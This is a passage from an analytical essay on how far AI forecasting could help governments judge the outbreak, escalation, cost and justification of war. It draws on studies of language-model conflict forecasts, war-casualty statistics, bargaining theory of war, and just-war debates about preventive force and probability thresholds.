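Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event. In the seven least covered countries, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. It identified all 53 real escalations, a recall of 1, but only a quarter of its predictions were correct, so its F1 was 0.403. In the most covered group (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases. It was right in 115 of them, but its F1 was 0 because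 it missed all five escalations.

| Forecaster | Least covered | Middle | Most covered | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |

Overall, GPT-4o did no better than a forecast of escalation every time. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones and do not forecast. This describes their answers well but is not very surprising, because a model given only "Yemen" and a date has little to go on except Yemen's reputation. Nemkova writes that the models had all the information the regression had, but they lacked the figures for the preceding month. The regression had also learned from 968 earlier cases in the same countries.

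In a second round, Nemkova gave the models counts of violent events in three earlier months. Llama's overall score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168. This is more worrying, since extra evidence should not make a forecaster worse. Even so, the counts were older than the regression's data and did not include deaths, and she accepts that the models might do better with richer evidence. Both models date from 2024, and she did not test newer ones that reason at length before answering. Her results are a good reason not to ask a language model about a conflict without giving it news, but they are weak evidence of what a current system with access to the news could do.

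The regression did not do well in absolute terms either. In the least covered countries, it predicted 64 percent of escalations, and 71 percent of its alarms were false.

### New wars and continuing wars

Researchers built statistical early-warning systems long before language models existed. Teams in Uppsala and Oslo developed one of the best known, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of how many people armed conflict will kill in each country. Such systems are much better at forecasting wars that are already under way than new ones.

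The rule "nothing will change" scores well because most wars continue from one month to the next. If 30 of 150 countries are at war, and over the next month a war ends in one country and begins in another, the rule is right about 148 of the 150. But it misses the new war, as it would miss every new war. A system can therefore have a high average score and still be of little use to a government that is at peace and wants to know whether it will stay that way.

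Nemkova's regression has the same weakness. Its measurements all come from recent violence, so it gives the same forecast for two countries that have had none, even if one has a foreign army on its border. Language models may have an advantage here, because they can use reports of troop movements, evacuated embassies and failed talks before anyone has died. The models in the Iran test did use such reports.

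### AI forecasters on questions of every kind

AI systems improved very quickly at general forecasting in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) announced that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap had nearly closed by Metaculus's spring tournament, which compared a team of the best AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The programs finished 1.25 points behind on average, with a margin of error from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had finished 20 points behind. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every program.

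In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated set of questions about future events. Parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company. The superforecasters still had the best score on a leaderboard described in Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, but the top AI systems were within their margin of error. Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting AI, concedes that the comparison is weaker because the human panel last answered in 2024, on a different set of questions.

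On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future, written while the contest was still running, compared such results to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than a direct comparison on the same questions.

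Metaculus does not say how many of its spring questions were about war, or give separate scores by subject. It lists 17 subject categories for the questions, including geopolitics, nuclear risks, sport and cryptocurrencies. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Even ten questions about war would be a small sample, especially if several were about the same war.

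AI forecasters may do worse on war than their overall results suggest. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters examined how leading AI systems reasoned and found that the systems' main strategic errors were in assessing political and business leaders' incentives and judging whether those leaders would follow through on their plans. Forecasters needed the same abilities to predict Russia's invasion.

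### Outbreak, escalation and outcome

The evidence that language models can predict the outbreak of war is encouraging but limited. Five models correctly expected an attack on Iran the day before it happened, but by then an enormous force was in place and the press was full of warnings. A government would want months of warning, as American intelligence had in 2021 before Russia invaded Ukraine, and a record of false alarms, but published tests of language models provide neither.

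Evidence on how well AI predicts escalation is mixed. The Iran models were fairly good at predicting that the fighting would spread but poor at predicting which limits governments would respect. The only test across many countries used older models that were given almost no information. Repeating it with current systems that can read the news would be quite cheap, and would teach us more about how well AI forecasts war than another general forecasting tournament.

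The Iran forecasts made once the war had begun were roughly right about how long the fighting would last. Nobody has shown that an AI can forecast how many people a war will kill or whether it will achieve its aims.

A government considering a first strike also needs to forecast what will happen if it attacks and what will happen if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

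## What limits any forecast of a war's course and cost?

Some errors in forecasting a war come from poor analysis, which a better analyst could correct. Others arise because the opponent hides information, because wars escalate, and because a government can't observe both what happens if it fights and what happens if it doesn't. Princeton University's *Limits to prediction*, the reading for a course on forecasting, asks whether the limits on predicting social events will disappear as data and computing power grow. For war, the answer depends on which of these sources of error limits the forecast.

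### Getting more out of the same facts

Political scientists usually compare two countries' military power with the capability ratio. They take each country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending, and average the six shares. If one country averages 6 percent and the other 2 percent, the first has 6/8, or 75 percent, of the pair's power.

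Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They then used machine learning to build a new measure of relative power from the same data, and it predicted the outcomes roughly ten times better. The ratio did badly partly because it combined the figures crudely, and more skill can remove that kind of limit.

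But a tenfold improvement on a very small gain may still be small. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the error in a random guess, for example, removing ten times as much would still leave 80 percent. Most of these disputes were also threats and clashes that never became wars. And figures for steel and soldiers don't cover morale, war plans or foreign aid, so a forecast based on them alone would probably have made Russia a heavy favourite in 2022.

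### Why would rational states fight at all?

An opponent may keep the most important facts secret. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 20. War is then worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

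Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on a split. First, a state has private information about its strength and its resolve (how much it is willing to suffer), and a reason to misrepresent both. A weak state that admits its weakness will get a worse deal. In one of his examples, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan knew more than Russia did about how good Japanese forces were, but it could not show this to the Russians without giving away some of its advantage. Second, a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

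*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues from the first reason that researchers can identify the states that might fight, but that predicting which crises will become wars will probably prove little better than chance. Anything both sides know about each other should affect the terms of a settlement, not whether they reach one. If everyone can see that a state has doubled its army, for example, its opponent will concede more and neither will need to fight. So when one crisis leads to war and a similar one ends in a deal, the difference must be due to something the states could not see beforehand. The "error term" in the title is the statistical term for everything a model leaves unexplained.

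He illustrates this with the same dispute over 100, except that state A no longer knows what a war would cost state B. That cost could be anything from 0 to 50, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 65, B would keep 35 by accepting, so B fights if a war would cost it less than 15, which has a 30 percent chance of being true. A takes the risk because demanding 65 brings it 54.5 on average, more than the 50 it would get by demanding 50, which B would be sure to accept.

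Gartzke originally put the chance of war in such an example at 50 percent. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected the calculation, because A also has to allow for its own costs of war and so demands less. If C is the highest cost that B might face, the chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30 percent when C is 50. This weakens the comparison with a coin toss, because the chance of war now depends on A's costs and on A's uncertainty about B's, and someone who could estimate these would do better than chance. Coletta and Gartzke warn that they are difficult to measure.

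Visible facts seem to help. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, from a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports that the likelihood of conflict is about 70 percent in grave crises and 37 percent in less serious ones. If the two kinds were equally common, a forecaster who ignored the difference would predict 53.5 percent every time and average a Brier score of 0.249 (lower is better). One who used it would average 0.222, which is an improvement but leaves most of the uncertainty.

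### What if an AI could read the other side's messages?

Gartzke allows that observers might be able to predict conflict if they had the states' private information. American intelligence agencies had some such information in 2021, when intercepted messages helped them foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead.

In the example, if an AI told A exactly what a war would cost B, A would demand slightly less than the most B would give up, and there would be no war. Much cruder information would also help. Suppose the AI can tell A only whether B's cost is above or below 25. If it is above, A can demand 75 without risking war. If it is below, A's best demand is 52.5, which carries a 10 percent risk of war. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall risk falls from 30 percent to 5 percent. Better intelligence could therefore remove much of what Gartzke calls the error term.

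B would be worse off under this peace, however, because its average return would fall from about 37 to 25 if A knew B's costs exactly. B therefore has good reason to encrypt its messages, plant false ones or tell its commanders the plan as late as possible. Some of what A wants to know may also not exist yet. No one can intercept a leader's decision to attack before he has made it, and even he may not know how his army and his public will react to the first thousand deaths.

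Better information might even cause wars when a state can't commit to keeping its promises. Suppose B has an even chance of beating A today but will have an 80 percent chance in ten years. B can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. The more certain A is that B will overtake it, the stronger its reason to attack now. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this argument to a state that is about to develop an AI far more capable than people. Gartzke replies that such wars should be rare because they would be so destructive that states would try hard to avoid them. That is only partly reassuring, since rare and very destructive wars make the cost of war so hard to forecast.

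### How many people would it kill?

Most wars are fairly small, but a few are so large that they dominate any average. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) analysed this pattern in the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset fitted a power law, in which the probability of a war killing x people is proportional to x to the power of −1.53 (± 0.07). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes these results.

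The chance that one of these wars kills more than x people is then

(7,061 / x)^0.53

About a quarter of them would kill more than 100,000 people, 7 percent more than a million and 2 percent more than 10 million. To find the median, set the chance to one half. This gives 7,061 × 2^(1/0.53), or about 26,000 deaths. (The median of all 95 wars is only 7,900, because nearly half of them are below the threshold.)

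The mean is a much bigger problem. Each time x grows tenfold, wars that deadly become only about 3.4 times rarer. Wars between 1 and 10 million deaths therefore add about three times as much to the average as wars between 100,000 and 1 million, and the next band up adds three times as much again. If nothing stops the curve, the mean is infinite. In reality the number of people sets a limit, so calculating a mean requires choosing a cap, C, on how many a war could kill. If no war exceeds the cap, the mean is

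7,061 × (0.53 / 0.47) × [(C / 7,061)^0.47 − 1] / [1 − (7,061 / C)^0.53]

Someone could instead keep the larger wars in the calculation and count each of them as killing exactly C people, which gives higher figures:

| Cap on deaths | Mean if no war exceeds the cap | Mean if larger wars count as the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 240,000 | 450,000 |
| 100 million | 700,000 | 1.3 million |

The median stays at around 26,000 throughout. With the higher cap and no wars beyond it, the 1.5 percent of wars that kill more than 10 million people account for two thirds of the mean.

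A single very large war can greatly raise the average death toll. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 38 wars between states since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths. Adding one war the size of the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle, would raise that average to about 517,000.

This matters because philosophers judge proportionality by expected harm, which is a mean. An AI could forecast the typical war very well and still misjudge the expected harm badly. Suppose it gives a war a 0.15 percent chance of killing 30 million people when the true chance is 1.5 percent. Its estimate is then about 400,000 expected deaths too low. But if the war stays small, as it almost certainly will, both probabilities get a nearly perfect Brier score. It would take hundreds of wars to tell them apart, and a new war between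 states has begun only about once every two years.

### Could a forecaster see which wars will grow?

Someone deciding about a particular war knows facts about it, such as who would fight, and a good forecaster would use them. A border clash between two small, isolated states is much less likely to kill 10 million people than a war between nuclear powers.

Clauset and colleagues give some reason to doubt that knowing a war's starting point helps much. They looked at how annual deaths changed during wars between 1946 and 2008. Large wars had usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of fighting carried a roughly 10 percent risk that annual deaths would double and a 1 percent risk that they would rise at least tenfold. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states did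 not.

Clauset and colleagues also simulated a civil war in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. For each country, most of the simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and 1 million, a range that a cabinet could hardly plan around. The simulations treated escalation as a matter of chance and ignored who was fighting and why, and the researchers accept that such details might narrow the range. But when Kushwaha, Lee and their team sorted conflicts into types, they found that a conflict's type was almost no help in predicting how destructive it would become, according to ScienceBlog. That may be because most of today's data records deaths by year rather than by battle.

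Researchers also disagree about the curve. If no war exceeds the 100 million cap, moving the exponent by its margin of error changes the mean death toll from about 480,000 to more than a million. Clauset acknowledges that the curve fits only above the threshold and that few large wars are available to test it. The data leave out civilian deaths, so the full harm is greater than any of these figures.

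The biggest dispute is whether the pattern changed after 1945. Clauset finds that the relative peace since then could easily be luck, and that it would have to last about another hundred years to prove otherwise. This doesn't prove that the danger has stayed the same. Statisticians at the University of Oslo reanalysed the same data and reached partly different conclusions. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also reports changes in the pattern, including around the two world wars and the end of the Cold War. If the critics are right, the older wars are a poor guide to the next one, which leaves even fewer wars to learn from.

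### The forecast that nobody can check

A government deciding whether to go to war needs a forecast of what will happen if it fights and another of what will happen if it doesn't, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. Suppose an AI predicts 10,000 deaths if the cabinet strikes first and 25,000 if it waits. The cabinet strikes, and 11,000 people die, close to the forecast. But if the neighbouring country would otherwise have sent its troops home, those people died needlessly, and the accuracy of the first forecast would not reveal this.

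The AI's overall record will also be incomplete. If a government strikes whenever the AI puts the chance of attack above 90 percent, it can check how accurate the lower forecasts were, but not the ones that led to war, because the strike removes the chance to see whether the enemy would have attacked.

Comparing many past crises is of limited help, because governments choose when to fight. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors use forecasts to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. In one well-known set of hospital records, patients with asthma seemed less likely to die of pneumonia, because doctors had treated them more intensively. A model that ignored the extra treatment would have recommended sending them home. An AI trained on the history of war could similarly rate a dangerous border as safe when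 it has stayed quiet only because one side kept a large army there. Researchers can test medical treatments by assigning them at random, but they can't test wars this way.

Enemy archives and defectors might later show what the neighbour intended. That evidence can make one account of what would otherwise have happened much more plausible than another, but it can't show how many people would have died in a war that never took place.

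### Opponents adapt

Unlike a hurricane, an enemy might change course because of a forecast. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that once an organisation acts on an automated decision system's predictions, the system can change the outcomes it was designed to predict.

Suppose an AI learns from past crises that field hospitals near a border are the best sign that a neighbour's military exercise is really an invasion. Once the neighbour finds out, it can build hospitals when it wants to bluff and hide them when it wants to attack. The sign is then no longer reliable, however well it fitted the old data. Gartzke compares this to poker, where players can't repeat a bluff for long because the others learn from it. A more skilled AI would notice the change sooner, but the neighbour may have an AI as well.

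Adaptation also makes forecasts harder to score. If the AI gives an attack an 80 percent chance, the government may reinforce the border and the neighbour may call the attack off. The forecast then gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though 80 percent may have been the correct chance without the reinforcements. Conversely, if the neighbour learns that the AI has forecast an attack, it may fear a first strike and attack earlier than planned.

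### Better than the leaders' own guess?

Defenders of AI forecasting can accept these limits and reply that leaders face them too. A government has to act on some estimate of how a war will go, so the AI's estimate only has to be better than the one the government would otherwise have used. That may not be hard, because people almost always overestimate what military force will achieve, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Russia's leaders did so in both 1904 and 2022.

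Better analysis could also correct overconfidence. Gartzke assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average, but if leaders regularly overrate their chances, an outsider can expect the mistake and allow for it. In the dispute over 100, suppose each state believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each then expects fighting to be worth 60, and no split can give both 60. If an AI persuaded each that its chance was only 65 percent, each would accept 45, and they could settle even though their estimates still couldn't both be right.

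This is a good argument for using AI to challenge a leader's optimism, provided that the AI's forecasts are not optimistic too. An AI that had learned from the forecasters and military experts who expected Kyiv to fall would have largely confirmed what Putin already believed. One that put the chance of Kyiv falling at 50 percent would have scored better than those forecasters and experts, and might have given him a reason to ask what would happen if the city held out.

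## Would better facts settle whether there is a just cause?

People who disagree about whether a country has a just cause for war often disagree about the facts, such as whether the other side attacked, who ordered the attack, or whether the other side has the weapons it is accused of having. An AI that analyses facts better would help to resolve these disputes. Other disputes continue even when everyone accepts the same facts, because they are about which wrongs are serious enough to justify war and how certain a state must be before it acts.

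### What can facts settle?

In March 2010, an explosion sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. South Korea took several weeks to attribute the sinking to North Korea, which denied responsibility. Until then, South Korea could hardly claim to have suffered an armed attack, because an old mine or an accident might have sunk the ship. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, mention the case as an example of how difficult attribution can be. They expect cyber attacks to be even harder to trace, since attackers can plant false clues in the code. An AI that attributed attacks correctly more often than human investigators might prevent a war against the wrong country.

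The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 also depended on the factual claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Buchanan and Keohane wrote in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that, nine months after the invasion, the United States had arguably failed to show either that the weapons were there or that it had had good reason to think so. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles. A better analyst might have removed the main public reason for the war before it began, if the government had let the analyst see the evidence and had reported the answer honestly.

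Knowing that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction would not have changed everyone's mind about the war. Tony Blair, who took Britain into it as prime minister, told the BBC in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam Hussein if he had known this, although he would have needed different arguments. He could accept the corrected fact without changing his judgment because he thought there was more than one reason to fight.

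Sometimes nobody can establish the facts in time. Deeks and colleagues imagine that a program running on servers in state A causes deadly explosions at power stations in state B. State A denies having written the program but refuses to switch off the servers, and B can't find out who is behind the attack. An AI might identify the attacker. If it can't, B has to decide whether it may fire a missile at the servers without knowing who attacked it, a question that investigation can't answer.

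### Must a state wait for a distant threat to come closer?

A preventive war is fought against a threat that is neither present nor imminent. Suppose everyone accepts an AI's estimate that a hostile neighbour has a 40 percent chance of attacking in about ten years, once it has rearmed, and that a war then would kill five times as many people as a war now.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), would still forbid the war. He allows a state to strike first only if its enemy has shown that it intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. A neighbour that is only growing stronger has not yet done anything to justify a war. Walzer also worries that a looser rule would permit too many wars, since nearly every state has a rival that might be dangerous one day.

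Buchanan and Keohane assume that states may sometimes use force to stop massive human rights violations already under way. If so, they argue, it may also be permissible to use force to prevent them when the risk is grave enough. They compare this to the law of conspiracy, which lets the police arrest plotters before the crime. But they don't trust states to judge their own cases. Under their proposal, a state that wanted a preventive war would have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council, sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, and let an impartial body evaluate the war afterwards. Either the attacking state or the states that had opposed it could face sanctions, depending on what that body found. If the Council blocked the war, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

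Reactions to two Israeli attacks suggest how much the distinction matters in practice. Many people think Israel was justified in striking first in 1967, when Egypt's army had massed near the border. But *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) notes that the Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The article supports keeping the option of preventive force, and criticizes President Bush mainly for using it almost alone and for overly ambitious ends.

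An AI that analyses facts better would weaken one common objection to preventive war, that nobody can see far enough ahead. Buchanan and Keohane observe that Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that by then averting the threat required greater sacrifices. With good enough forecasts, Britain and France might have known in 1936 what they learned by 1939. But Walzer's main objection would still stand, because even a perfect forecast describes what a state will do, not what it has done.

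The comparison with conspiracy is convincing when the neighbour's leaders are already planning an attack, but such planning is fairly close to what Walzer requires anyway. The comparison is much less convincing for a country whose future leaders might turn hostile. The impartial review is incomplete too, because inspectors could establish whether the weapons existed but not whether the neighbour would have used them.

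### May people kill to resist a bloodless invasion?

Suppose an AI correctly tells a small country that an invading army will kill nobody if nobody resists. The invader wants to replace the government and control the ports, and will otherwise leave people alone. If the country fights, 3,000 invaders and 2,000 of its own people will die.

David Rodin, in *War and Self-Defense* (2002), argues that the usual defence of fighting back, which compares a country repelling an invader to a person fighting off an attacker, fails in a case like this. A person may kill only to protect something of comparable value to life, and this invader threatens only the lives of those who resist. It would be wrong to shoot someone to stop them from tampering with a ballot box, so it is hard to see why a country may shoot 3,000 people to keep its elections.

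Rodin's critics include the philosophers Helen Frowe and Jeff McMahan. One common reply is that a threat to kill anyone who resists is still a threat to kill. If a mugger threatens to stab his victim unless she hands over her wallet, she may refuse, and she may defend herself if he attacks. Another reply is that losing political freedom may be less bad for one person than dying, but an invasion takes it from millions at once, and their losses may add up. Critics also point out that if victims always had to give in, a powerful state could take whatever it liked by promising not to shoot first.

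The mugger argument is good but incomplete. It explains why people may stand in the invader's way and shoot back. It is less clear that it justifies shooting first, which an army facing tanks usually has to do. The argument from millions of smaller losses does justify that, but only if enough of them can outweigh a death. Whether they can is a dispute about weighing harms that also comes up under proportionality.

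Better forecasts could even make this dispute harder to avoid. In real invasions, people can justify resisting by saying they have no reason to believe the invader's promises. If a reliable forecast showed that the invader would keep those promises, people could no longer give that reason and would have to decide whether self-government is worth killing for.

### Does a rescue need the Security Council's permission?

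In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It did so without the Security Council's approval, which Russia and China would have vetoed. People argued partly about facts, such as how many people Yugoslav forces had killed and whether more diplomacy would have worked. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which investigated the war, concluded in 2000 that it was illegal but legitimate. But others who accepted the commission's facts thought the war was legal, or thought it was illegitimate.

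The legal theorist Fernando Tesón argues in *Humanitarian Intervention* that governments have rights against outsiders only because they protect the rights of their own people. A government that massacres its people loses its claim to be left alone, so a state that rescues them does not wrong that government. On this view, it's hard to see how a veto in the UN Security Council could make the rescue wrong.

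The Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries, declared in 2000 that it rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention", which it said had no basis in the UN Charter. Many of its members were former colonies and had seen stronger states present conquest as rescue. The best argument for their position is that, even if a particular rescue might do good, powerful states will abuse the exception if every state may decide for itself when to intervene, and weak states will suffer. Some lawyers reply that the Genocide Convention already obliges states to act, but Buchanan and Keohane note that this is contestable because the Charter takes priority over other treaties.

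If all sides trusted an AI to verify massacres, false pretexts for war would be harder to sustain, which would address part of the worry about abuse. But the AI would not show who has the authority to act on its findings, or whether saving people in one country justifies weakening a rule that protects people in many others.

### Can a claim to lost territory expire?

Armenian forces captured Nagorno-Karabakh and seven surrounding districts in the early 1990s, although the land belonged to Azerbaijan under international law. They still held the land under a 1994 ceasefire when Azerbaijan attacked in 2020 and took much of it back.

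Two pairs of lawyers accepted this history and published opposite conclusions in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2021. Dapo Akande and Antonios Tzanakopoulos argued that an occupation continues the original armed attack while it lasts, so the victim keeps its right of self-defence. Otherwise, they reasoned, an invader could secure its conquest by holding out long enough. Tom Ruys and Felipe Rodríguez Silvestre argued that once the fighting has stopped and the new situation has lasted a long time, the ban on settling territorial disputes by force applies, so the victim can no longer use force to take the territory back.

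Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, mentions a possible middle position, in which the occupation may technically continue the attack, but force may not be necessary if the victim can negotiate the invader's withdrawal. Forecasts would matter here, because someone has to estimate whether talks would succeed. After 26 years without a settlement, Azerbaijan could argue that further talks would fail.

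The older a claim is, the less the facts can settle it. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 over a grievance dating from 1833. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can cancel a claim that was once valid, partly because people who had nothing to do with the original wrong have built their lives around the land. But letting time alone turn theft into ownership seems to reward the thief. An AI could search every archive and establish who held the islands in 1833, but it would not learn from the archives how many years must pass before a claim lapses.

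### How sure is sure enough?

A cabinet with a neighbour's army at its border might try to avoid these disputes by asking only whether an attack is imminent. It would still have to make moral choices to answer that question, even though it seems like one for a forecaster.

Buchanan and Keohane call the idea of imminence "somewhat vague". People usually apply it to missiles already in the air, but also to troops that have mobilised with apparently hostile intent. Under a broader test quoted in JUSTICE, a legal journal, imminence also depends on how much harm the attack would do and whether the state would have a later chance to stop it with less damage. So if two attacks are equally likely and equally close, the one that would kill more people might count as imminent when the other doesn't.

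How probable the attack has to be is also partly a moral question. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

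The same reasoning gives a threshold for war. Suppose the cabinet can either strike now or wait, and p is the probability that the neighbour will attack if it waits. If it strikes when no attack was coming, it has started a mistaken war, which has a moral cost of W. If it waits and the attack comes, it has failed to defend its people, which has a moral cost of F. (F is how much worse it is to wait than to strike when an attack really is coming, and W is how much worse it is to strike than to wait when none is.) The expected cost of striking is (1 − p) × W and the expected cost of waiting is p × F, so striking is better when

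p × F > (1 − p) × W

Adding p × W to both sides gives p × (W + F) > W. The cabinet should therefore strike only if

p > W / (W + F)

Suppose the AI puts the chance of attack at 60 percent. If starting a mistaken war is as bad as failing to stop an attack, the cabinet should strike when the chance is above 50 percent, so it should strike here. If a mistaken war is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the cabinet should wait.

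| How bad a mistaken war is, compared with failing to defend | Threshold | Strike at 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% | Yes |
| Equally bad | 50% | Yes |
| Four times as bad | 80% | No |
| Ten times as bad | 91% | No |

The last row uses the ratio of the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Two ministers could fully accept the AI's 60 percent and vote opposite ways because one agrees with Blackstone and the other thinks a government's first duty is to its own citizens.

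Better forecasts make such disagreements rarer. Ministers with thresholds of 50 and 80 percent disagree only when the probability lies between the two. If better intelligence moves it from 60 percent to 95 or to 10, they will vote the same way. But if an opponent hides its plans or has not yet made up its mind, even an excellent forecaster's estimate may stay between the two thresholds.

The formula also allows only two options, although the cabinet could instead reinforce the border or keep negotiating. And it treats the killing of soldiers who were never going to attack as one harm to weigh against others. Someone who thinks those soldiers have a right not to be killed may say that this misdescribes the wrong, however large W is. Downey, in *Algorithmic Predictions and Pre-emptive Violence*, objects that the "irreparable decisiveness" of a pre-emptive strike is often at odds with predictions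 that are only probable. That is a good reason to set W high, since a cabinet that waits can often decide again tomorrow, but can't undo a strike. The cabinet still shouldn't ignore probabilities, because it relies on one when it waits too.

### Could the AI report the probability and leave the rest to people?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this suggestion about scientists in 1956. He replied to Rudner that they don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Similarly, an AI could tell the cabinet that the chance of attack is 60 percent and leave W and F to the ministers.

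Rudner had expected this reply. He thought a scientist who gives a probability of 60 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 60 percent is the right figure, and so faces the same problem. His argument isn't decisive, because an AI could give a range or keep revising its estimate as evidence comes in.

Heather Douglas made a stronger objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Dioxin would look more dangerous if they counted doubtful slides as tumours and safer if they did not. They had to choose which mistake to risk before anyone could calculate a probability.

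An AI that analyses a military build-up has to decide whether a convoy of ambulances is part of an exercise or a preparation for war, whether to include a report from an unreliable informant, and when to stop looking for more evidence. It also has to define "attack". In a hypothetical example, it might put the chance that the neighbour will fire across the border within a year at 70 percent, that it will seize territory within a year at 35 percent, and that it will launch a full invasion within 30 days at 10 percent. All three forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, but only the first is above a threshold of 50 percent. A minister who heard only that figure might vote for war to prevent a skirmish. Each event needs its own threshold, because failing to prevent a skirmish is much less bad than failing to prevent a conquest.

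Developers make some of these choices long before a crisis. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that many design decisions made in peacetime build legal interpretations and value judgements into military technologies. Deeks and colleagues give the example of a state that is reluctant to use force, which would train its system on different historical cases from a state that reads the UN Charter more permissively. They also think a system might absorb its makers' preconceptions about particular foreign countries. A cabinet could then receive a figure that already reflects its own country's attitude to war and mistake it for independent evidence.

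The AI can still report its number instead of announcing a verdict, but the number alone is not enough. Deeks and colleagues warn that officials who are told only that an attack is 90 percent likely may act without understanding where the figure comes from. They would like a system to list its grounds, such as satellite images of troops, stockpiles of weapons and the other state's past behaviour, so that leaders can see what is missing. If it also gave separate forecasts for several definitions of an attack, and showed how far each would change without the doubtful evidence, ministers could make most of the moral choices themselves, though they would still depend on the AI to identify those choices.

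### Would AI change the law?

Deeks and colleagues think that states will inevitably use machine learning to help them decide when to act in self-defence. The technology could estimate how much damage a state would suffer if it did not strike first, how much it would cause if it struck unnecessarily, and how much the enemy would inflict in return. Health officials routinely compare the harm from failing to act with the harm from acting unnecessarily, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that political and military leaders do so in similar detail before a war.

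They also see serious obstacles. Machine learning finds correlations, but states go to war in such different circumstances that past cases may be a poor guide. States also bluff, as Iraq may have done when it moved troops towards Kuwait's border during the 1990s. There have been relatively few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945, which may be a reason to postpone such systems. This shortage matters less for today's language models, which learn from a vast range of text, than it did for the systems of 2018, but it still leaves few attacks on which to test a model.

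Deeks and colleagues doubt that programmers can turn contested terms like "necessity" into precise code. Roscini agrees, and adds that AI systems can't understand the meaning of concepts or reason abstractly. That claim comes from a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which predates the language models that governments now use. These models learn how people use the word "necessary", so a programmer doesn't need to define it. This makes coding less of a problem, but it raises the question of whose usage the models have learned, since lawyers disagree about it.

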